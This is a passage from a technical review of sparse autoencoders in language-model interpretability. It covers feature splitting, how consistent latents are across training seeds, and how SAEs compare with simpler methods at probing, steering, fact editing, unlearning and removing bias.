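The general latent had large holes in the middle-sized dictionary and almost none in the largest, which also had separate latents for the three narrower groups. The researchers explain this using the example of a general feature for pets and specific features for dogs and cats. With one latent for all three features, an SAE learns mostly "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat" mixed in. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and with three it can represent each feature separately. Hedging and splitting would then be stages that end once the dictionary is large enough.

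An SAE needs enough active latents as well as a large enough dictionary. The dip at middle sizes disappeared when the group let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that setting L0 too low caused much of the splitting.

This partly agrees with Leask and colleagues. If larger dictionaries recover additional atoms, smaller ones must be incomplete, and a latent can persist across sizes while new ones appear beside it. It differs on latents that combine several concepts. In the GPT-2 experiments, the dictionary grew 128-fold but L0 stayed between 35 and 44, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. Combined latents in GPT-2 could therefore result from keeping L0 low, and the stitching experiments can't rule this out.

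The disagreement over absorption depends partly on an assumption about feature strengths. An absorbing SAE has to reduce the general latent's strength by some share of the specific feature's strength. If the specific feature can be much stronger than the general one, the general latent would sometimes need a negative value. Latents can't be negative, so absorption would make the reconstruction worse. Peng and colleagues assume that the specific feature is sometimes this much stronger. In the simplest experiments by Chanin and colleagues, both features always had the same strength. Nobody has established which is closer to the truth for first letters in Gemma.

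The 70 percent figure is also weaker evidence against absorption than it seems. Absorption can leave a general latent's decoder direction intact while its encoder stops it from firing on some inputs, so the latent would still count as a match. Peng and colleagues also compared activations, and 60 and 66 percent of latents had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a latent in every larger SAE. But a latent that fires at constant strength on 10 percent of inputs could stop firing on almost half of those inputs and still pass that test. The labelled hierarchies are more convincing because they directly show which cases a latent misses.

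A similar test on a language model's residual stream would need wide dictionaries with a high L0. The first-letter experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs with at most about 65,000 latents. In those SAEs, a higher L0 reduced absorption but also made the first-letter latents less precise.

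## Whether two training runs find the same latents

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If latents stand for features that the language model uses, changing the seed should change little except the order of the latents. Researchers can check this without knowing the true features by training several SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and comparing their latents.

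### Comparing two dictionaries

Latent 500 in one SAE has no particular connection to latent 500 in another, so researchers first have to pair the latents up. They usually measure the similarity of two latents with the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They can compare encoder weights in the same way.

The quick method finds each latent's nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but several latents may share the same neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity. Suppose latents A1 and A2 have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1, but 0.1 and 0.2 with B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both, so the average similarity is 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, which lowers the average to 0.55. This could happen if one run split a feature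 that the other run represents with a single latent.

EleutherAI reports in a blog post that one-to-one matching of two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory. However, most latents get the same partner under either matching rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues compared the two rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) and found that the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 percent.

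Most studies call a latent shared if its cosine similarity to its partner is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most 46 degrees. Chance alone wouldn't produce this, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, and the best of 32,768 random candidates would reach only about 0.15. But two latents that meet the threshold can still differ considerably. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, about half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

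Latents with similar decoder directions tend to have similar meanings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model describe paired latents and rate from 1 to 10 how well the two descriptions agreed. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Similar decoder directions don't guarantee that the latents of two SAEs activate equally strongly on the same text. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats this as a separate problem.

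### How many latents two runs share

The best-known measurements come from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They then matched latents between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

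By this rule, two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they reappear. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

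Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent of their latents. These figures are less exact than they look. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, earlier reported 53 percent for two SAEs of the same dictionary size at the same layer of Pythia.

On Pythia, overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. Overlap was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle layers. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty, including Gated ones, overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This fits earlier GPT-2 results, including those of Braun and colleagues, for which Paulo and Belrose cite overlaps above 90 percent. Those earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. Braun and colleagues also changed the training text with each seed, which makes high overlap harder to achieve.

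Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason the runs differ, although two runs could absorb a general feature into different specific latents. Absorption becomes less common as more latents are active, so if it were the main cause, a higher k should have made the runs more alike, but it made them less alike.

Song and colleagues showed on artificial data that runs can also disagree because the dictionary is too large, even when each has found the true features. When they gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features, the best match for each true feature had an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs averaged only 0.77 because the spare latents differed from run to run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60.

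Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose calculated detection scores for the latents of two SAEs. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was 87 percent accurate. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fires on characters inside longer words. A single training run will therefore leave out interpretable latents that another seed would have found.

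### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each latent reappears. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and a k of 64. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. The team calls a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. Across their tables for this setup, 45 to 52 percent of latents were stable and 8 to 10 percent were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and it was still about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

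Unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern on Pythia 160M, where average similarity between runs rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. In the Pythia MLP, however, Paulo and Belrose found many unshared latents that fired more often than those shared by all nine SAEs, so rarity doesn't explain all of the instability.

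Unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly activate on spelling patterns, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often activate on phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. "Substring" appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 percent, respectively. These figures exclude latents whose descriptions predicted their activations poorly.

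To measure how much the latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for the unstable latents' lower firing rates. Removing unstable latents still reduced explained variance only slightly and worsened the model's predictions modestly, while removing stable latents did much more damage. Part of the reason may be that stable latents reach high activations more often.

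### The same plane with different axes

A latent from one training run may be missing from another even when both runs' latents cover the same subspace. Suppose a two-dimensional feature lets part of the activation point anywhere in a plane. Latents can't have negative strengths, so an SAE needs at least three to cover the plane. Run A might place its latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

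If the activation points to 60 degrees with length 1, run B can reconstruct it exactly with one latent at strength 1. Run A gets the same vector by adding its latents at 0 and 120 degrees, each at strength 1. At 0 degrees, run A needs one latent and run B needs two. If all angles are equally common, both SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well and use the same number of latents on average, so training does not favour either. The two sets of latents span the same plane, but every latent is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so none counts as shared.

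Sparsity favours one run's solution over the other's only if the activation points to some angles more often than others. If it pointed only to 0, 120 or 240 degrees, run A would always need one latent and run B two, so training would favour run A's solution.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a harder case on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point combined eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces those latents spanned were still more similar between runs than expected by chance. The 20 features were distinct, so the instability doesn't show that there were no definite features to find.

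This agrees with a proof by Song and colleagues that TopK SAEs can learn a unique dictionary under ideal conditions. One condition is that two different sets of active features never produce the same activation. Any three directions in a plane violate this, because one of them is always a combination of the other two.

In GPT-2, the evidence for shared subspaces is less direct. The decoder directions of unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents captured another run's unstable latents almost as well as its own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked about equally well on another. However, a 450-dimensional region has far more dimensions than a plane, and the group doesn't claim that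 every unstable latent arises this way.

### Why the percentages differ

The main results look contradictory until you compare how each group obtained them:

| | Model and location | Latents | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | The same | 30% shared |
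| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction at least 0.7 | 75% reappear |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | One-to-one by decoder, no threshold | Average similarity 0.80 |

The 0.80 isn't a share of latents, so it can't contradict the 42 percent. The other figures differ in model, layer, dictionary size and whether the encoders also have to match. Model and dictionary size don't fully explain the differences between them. On the residual stream of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57 percent of latents at layer 7 were stable, so the average reappearance rate must have been above 54 percent. The stricter matching rule and the difference between the MLP and the residual stream are the most likely reasons for the remaining gap, but the two studies don't show how much each contributes.

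Results also vary a lot within one study. In the SAEs with 16,384 latents that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, 22 percent of latents were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 but only 1 percent at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the dictionary to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share at that GPT-2 layer to 9 percent but raised it from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. The results from the Pythia MLP, where larger dictionaries agreed less, therefore don't hold for every model.

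Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more between runs than L1 SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Ablating Archetypes* that Paulo and Belrose suggested different numbers of dead latents may explain part of this disagreement. A latent that never learns stays near its random starting direction and has no counterpart in other runs. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the L1 SAE did have more latents that rarely or never fired.

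The GPT-2 results support this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with an L0 of 62, and 81 percent of its latents were stable. Only 0.3 percent were unstable, so it can't have had many dead latents. The TopK SAE, with an L0 of 64, had 52 percent stable latents. But the L1 SAE's reconstruction was worse, explaining 83 percent of the variance compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE.

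### Making runs agree

Starting training runs with the same decoder directions can make them agree, but that agreement proves little. In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, whose decoder directions must stay close to weighted averages of cluster centres computed from the activations. These SAEs agreed well across training runs on vision models. Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run started with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

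A repeat of the comparison on Pythia 160M measured distance as one minus the average cosine between matched directions. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting weights ended 0.20 apart, and archetypal SAEs ended 0.17 apart. Ordinary SAEs that started from the cluster centres ended closest, at 0.11, and explained 91 percent of the variance, compared with 76 percent for archetypal SAEs. In another experiment, the archetypal SAEs started from different random weights. After 50 million tokens, they were still about 0.35 apart by a nearest-neighbour measure, while ordinary SAEs had come within 0.17 of each other. These results cover one layer and one group of settings, but they suggest that the shared start produced the agreement. Different Gemma Scope SAEs also share a seed, so matches between them may have the same cause.

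Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the cosine measure. If activations lie far from zero, their cluster centres all point roughly in the direction of the mean. In Pythia 160M, the average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.36, and subtracting the mean first reduced it to 0.002. Directions that stay near such centres will look similar by this measure whatever they represent.

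The same pair propose a change to ordinary SAEs that doesn't need a shared start. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung require the dot product of each latent's encoder weights e and decoder direction d to equal 1. They train a free vector a and calculate

e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) d

Under this constraint, a latent should output s when the activation is s times its own direction. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents, the constraint made decoder directions more similar between runs throughout training. It also nearly eliminated dead latents and usually improved reconstruction. However, it rules out some correct solutions, because a latent that uses a negative bias to stay inactive needs a product above 1. In the example worked by hand in the first section, the third latent's product is 1.56.

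Gerasimov and colleagues pooled directions from several SAEs instead of trying to prevent differences between runs. They collected the decoder directions, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After tuning on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored higher on automated interpretability (0.85 against 0.82) but slightly lower on the two SAEBench deletion tests. The method needs only a modest number of runs, though each has to be a full training run. Some of the chosen latents became less stable during tuning, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still help reconstruction.

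Replacing the encoder may also help. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best combination of directions separately for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, this improved agreement between dictionaries by 17.6 percent and agreement between strengths by 35.9 percent over the average of six types of SAE. The search takes more computation than a single encoder step and may find structure that the language model can't use.

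### How much training text, and what kind

So far, the runs being compared had usually seen the same amount of text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. They used the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were as follows:

| Training tokens | Gap in loss recovered, BatchTopK | Same partner by encoder and decoder, BatchTopK | Strictly matched, BatchTopK | Strictly matched, ReLU |
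|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.7 points | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 0.2 points | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 0.2 points | 83% | 29% | 47% |

With 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAEs already recovered almost as much of the loss as the reference, but only 2 percent of their latents were strict matches. Most latents had a recognisable counterpart, but average decoder similarity was only 0.45. Strict matches for BatchTopK also rose from 1 to 18 percent on Qwen3 8B and from 2 to 15 percent on Pythia 160M. High loss recovered is therefore weak evidence that individual latents have converged.

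The comparison doesn't measure seed dependence, and its figures may overstate how well runs with different seeds would match. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. It is also unclear how close to 100 percent the figures could get, since two runs on 500 million tokens with different seeds wouldn't match completely either.

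Ghosh and colleagues compared randomly sampled activations with activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The varied samples gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79 percent of comparisons but worse reconstruction. Their activation vectors were longer than usual, by 29 percent on average in the smallest sample for Gemma, so the samples no longer represented ordinary text.

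An SAE can also miss a concept because the concept is rare in its training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report by Kissane and colleagues, examines the refusal direction, which is the direction in a chat model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. For Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, SAEs trained on the Pile, a large general collection of text, couldn't reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable latents. The latent most closely related to refusal was too broad, and it steered the model less well than the refusal direction did.

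Kissane and colleagues then trained an SAE on chat data from the same model. It reconstructed the refusal direction with fewer, more interpretable latents and provided better latents for steering. Comparing seeds wouldn't have exposed the original problem, because SAEs trained on the same unsuitable text could learn nearly the same latents and still all lack a good one for refusal.

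## Probing, steering and editing compared with simpler methods

An SAE that misses some features, mixes others and varies with the random seed could still be the best tool for a practical task. Researchers have tested this by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on the same tasks. The simpler methods usually did better, though the scores in some comparisons are weaker evidence about SAEs than they appear.

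### Classifying text with a few latents

A latent's encoder weights work in nearly the same way as a linear probe's weights, but the SAE learns them without labels. Sparse probing combines the two methods by using labels to pick a few latents and then fitting a small classifier to their activations.

A classifier that uses only 16 SAE latents might help when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights and can fit chance patterns in the training data. The smaller classifier is much less able to do this, and if the latents stand for real concepts, it should also work better on unfamiliar text.

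In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with simpler classifiers on 113 binary classification datasets, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the layer 20 residual stream at the last token. For the SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They fitted five standard classifiers, from logistic regression to a small neural network, directly to the residual stream activations. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

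If you try many SAEs and report the best test score, some will beat the other methods by luck. The researchers therefore used validation scores to choose a method for each dataset, first from the other methods alone and then with SAE probes included. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score when its validation score overstates how well it performs.

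They then made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** they trained on as few as two examples.
- **Class imbalance:** positive examples made up anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the data.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Distribution shift:** the test texts in eight datasets differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

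SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average results at any level of the first three conditions. Under distribution shift, plain logistic regression usually did better. For label noise and distribution shift, the group compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data was no longer a good guide to the test data.

In one failure under distribution shift, a latent that detects the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one shifted dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents weren't the main problem.

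SAE probes looked better when they could use the whole text. An earlier, more favourable study had taken each latent's highest activation over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of the datasets, the share on which the SAE probe outperformed the baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the baseline probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 percent once the group added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

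### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues studied one practical task, detecting whether a request to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B has a harmful purpose. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, which included kinds of disguise absent from the training data. A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the test data.

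No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data. The team had predicted the opposite. The original SAEs had not been trained on real conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions tested whether it had lost the relevant information. On ordinary test data, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations, but on the shifted data they scored 0.048 lower. Further training on chat data reduced the second gap to 0.039. The reconstruction keeps most of what a probe needs, and what it loses matters mainly for unfamiliar examples.

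Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may lack some of the concepts or represent them badly. It may also have equally good latents for misleading cues, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the right latents than the misleading ones.

Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued in a comment on the post that such experiments don't test how well an SAE decomposes activations. He said they test whether a classifier should depend on few concepts, so even a perfect decomposition might not make sparse probes generalise better. This is a good reason not to conclude from the result that the latents are wrong. But it isn't a reason to monitor requests with an SAE, since a linear probe takes less compute and is nearly perfect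 at this task.

### Steering towards a concept

Steering with an SAE usually means adding a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream to move the model's output towards a concept, as in the refusal experiment on Qwen3. The simplest alternative is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Another is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

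*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. It took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. Each method had to detect the concept in new text and steer the model towards it while the model followed an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

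| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (trains small changes to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

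The bottom three rows suggest why the SAE did badly. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and chose the latent that best separated the training examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad descriptions account for most of the detection gap. Most concepts in the benchmark evidently had a suitable latent in the dictionary. The task can't be very demanding, though, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

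Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. Accurate detection doesn't guarantee good steering with other methods either, since the linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAE. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE's poor results are partly due to the descriptions, which often concern single tokens and miss abstract concepts. But given the steering result, latents for steering should be chosen by their effects instead.

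### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each latent an output score. They first list the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most. They then run the model once on the neutral words "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified, and look at the listed token that now ranks highest. If r is its rank among all V tokens and p its probability, they calculate

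P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without amplification. A high score means amplifying the latent promotes the tokens its direction points to.

Latents that match their input tokens are common in early layers, and latents that promote output tokens are common in late layers, as in Liu and Deng's analysis. Few latents do both. Amplifying a layer 8 latent for "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 latent that promotes "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, but amplifying it too much produced only the word "hair" repeated.

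The table compares their results on AxBench for Gemma 2 9B with those of Wu and colleagues:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured it, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

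The filtered latents come close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. But filtering can't explain the whole improvement, because the score at layer 31 had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387 before any filtering, perhaps because Arad and colleagues set the steering strength differently. The filtered averages also seem to include only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the other methods were scored on every concept. In a sample of latents from all layers, a cutoff of just 0.01 removed about 60 percent, so an SAE used this way can steer towards far fewer concepts than its dictionary size implies.

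Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with human-written labels. They searched posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums for latents that fire often in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and rarely in others. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with the chosen latents scored about as well as the LoRA score reported in AxBench, but below prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference, so better labels were enough to produce most of the gain.

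The comparison is also uneven because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels too, presumably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of those concepts. However, when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the rating for including the concept, most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting had closed. This supports their main point that many latents, if labeled correctly, do cause the model to write about what they detect. They describe steering as a controlled form of damage, more useful for checking a latent's label than for a finished product.

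Choosing only the single best latent may also be a mistake when a concept is split across several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best for steering across several tasks. Latents with directions similar to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, so including related latents may help.

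### Steering towards a language

Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, tested whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language. They asked 70 questions in each of 32 languages and combined two measures in a harmonic mean: how often the answer was in the right language and how relevant it was. The average scores, out of 100, were as follows:

| Method | Score |
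|---|---|
| Difference in means on the residual stream | 84.5 |
| Changing neurons that respond to particular languages | 80.1 |
| Asking for the language in the prompt | about 67 |
| Linear probe's direction | 48.6 |
| Difference in means on SAE latents | 42.3 |

The SAE's score is half that of the plain difference, but the two methods are more closely related than their names suggest. For the SAE version, the group averaged the latents' strengths in each language, subtracted one average from the other, scaled the result to a chosen length and passed it through the decoder. Let f̄, x̄ and ē be the average strengths, activations and reconstruction errors for a language. Every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error, so before the scaling

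W_dec(f̄_target − f̄_source) = (x̄_target − x̄_source) − (ē_target − ē_source)

The first bracket on the right is the plain difference in means. If the SAE's average error were the same in both languages, both methods would steer the model in the same direction. The SAE version can therefore do worse only if its average error differs between languages or the group applied it at a different layer or strength.

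Both explanations are plausible. The SAE version scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese and 11.3 for Vietnamese, while the plain difference scored 84.6 for Japanese and 96.9 for Vietnamese. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the SAE's training text may not have covered every language well. Public SAEs were also available at only five layers of the model, while the plain difference could use any layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that, because of these differences in layers and selection, the results can't be attributed to the SAE alone. The experiment does show that the SAE added nothing to a method that works well without it, but it provides little evidence about individual latents because it changes a great many of them at once.

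### Editing facts and removing knowledge

RAVEL, a test from 2024, measures whether researchers can change one fact about something and leave other facts alone. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of making a model believe that Paris is in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the model on text about Paris and on text about Tokyo, and encode the activations at each city's name with the SAE.
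2. Learn which latents' strengths to copy from Tokyo to Paris so that the country changes and the language doesn't.
3. Decode the edited latents, put the result back into the model and let it complete sentences about Paris.
4. Average two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others.

The same procedure works with neurons or with directions learned from labels. In 2024, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger applied the test to SAEs for GPT-2 small, using geographic facts. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE latents separated the facts less well than neurons did. *CLaS-Bench* reports that on MIB, a later benchmark, a supervised method that learns the relevant directions also beat SAE latents at finding the parts of a model that carry a given variable.

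A score on such a test is easier to interpret if you know what a good dictionary could achieve. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda used labels to build one for the task in which GPT-2 small must name who received an object. They calculated a direction for each relevant property, such as which name comes first, from the activations of sentences with that property. Editing with these supervised directions controlled the model's answers well. SAE latents were often interpretable but gave less control. Because the supervised directions worked, the SAEs' weaker control can't be explained by the model lacking suitable linear directions for this task.

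Unlearning means removing knowledge of a topic, typically a dangerous one, without harming the rest of the model. In 2024, Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to do this by finding latents that fire much more often on text about biology than on ordinary text, and forcing them to negative values whenever they fire. The method succeeds if the model's accuracy falls on questions about hazardous biology and stays the same on other subjects. It worked less well than existing unlearning methods.

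Later methods either check whether an input concerns the forbidden topic before making an edit, or use the SAE to decide how to change the model's weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the first approach avoids unnecessary edits and the second needs no controller while the model runs. But researchers haven't compared these methods on removing the same knowledge, keeping the same skills and resisting the same attempts to teach the knowledge back, so it is unclear how much of any improvement comes from the SAE.

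### Removing gender bias from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues reported one of the early successes, an experiment on gender bias. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies, using data in which profession and gender always went together, so the classifier could rely on gender. They then inspected the latents that influenced the classifier and deleted those they judged to be about gender. The classifier then relied much less on gender, although the method used no examples that separated gender from profession.

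Deleting gendered words from the biographies, a much simpler method, also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and is now less confident that the SAE method will work on harder cases. But Marks still considers the general approach promising, because few other methods can remove a misleading cue without data that isolates it.

Word deletion doesn't need such data either, but someone has to know which words reveal gender, much as someone using the SAE method has to recognise a gender latent. The SAE method should work better when a misleading cue, such as a writer's tone, isn't tied to particular words, but the biography experiment doesn't test that.

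### Does better reconstruction mean better results?

SAEBench turns several of these experiments into standard tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They scored each SAE on reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL and unlearning. They also scored each one on the two deletion tests from the earlier comparison of sparsity rules. These tests are based on the gender experiment and remove either a misleading cue or only one class.

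Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than their rivals at a given L0, but scored best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values. The benchmark compares SAEs with one another, so even the best score doesn't show that an SAE is the right choice for a task. Karvonen and colleagues say that methods without SAEs do better on several of its tasks.

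Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of these measures, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. In one check, Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. On the single-class deletion test with 50 latents deleted, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before you could trust a comparison based on one run each. On the newer version of sparse probing with five latents, a difference of 0.008 was enough.

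A more serious problem with both deletion tests was that, with 500 latents deleted, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, implying that training made them worse. For two of four SAEs, scores on the misleading-cue test fell with training even when only ten latents were deleted. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that had recovered the features better scored lower on this test when many latents were deleted. Chanin recommends using neither test.

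This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of the five measures they led on were these deletion tests. Their lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL doesn't depend on those tests. For the same reason, the last two columns of the earlier table of sparsity rules can't support a ranking.

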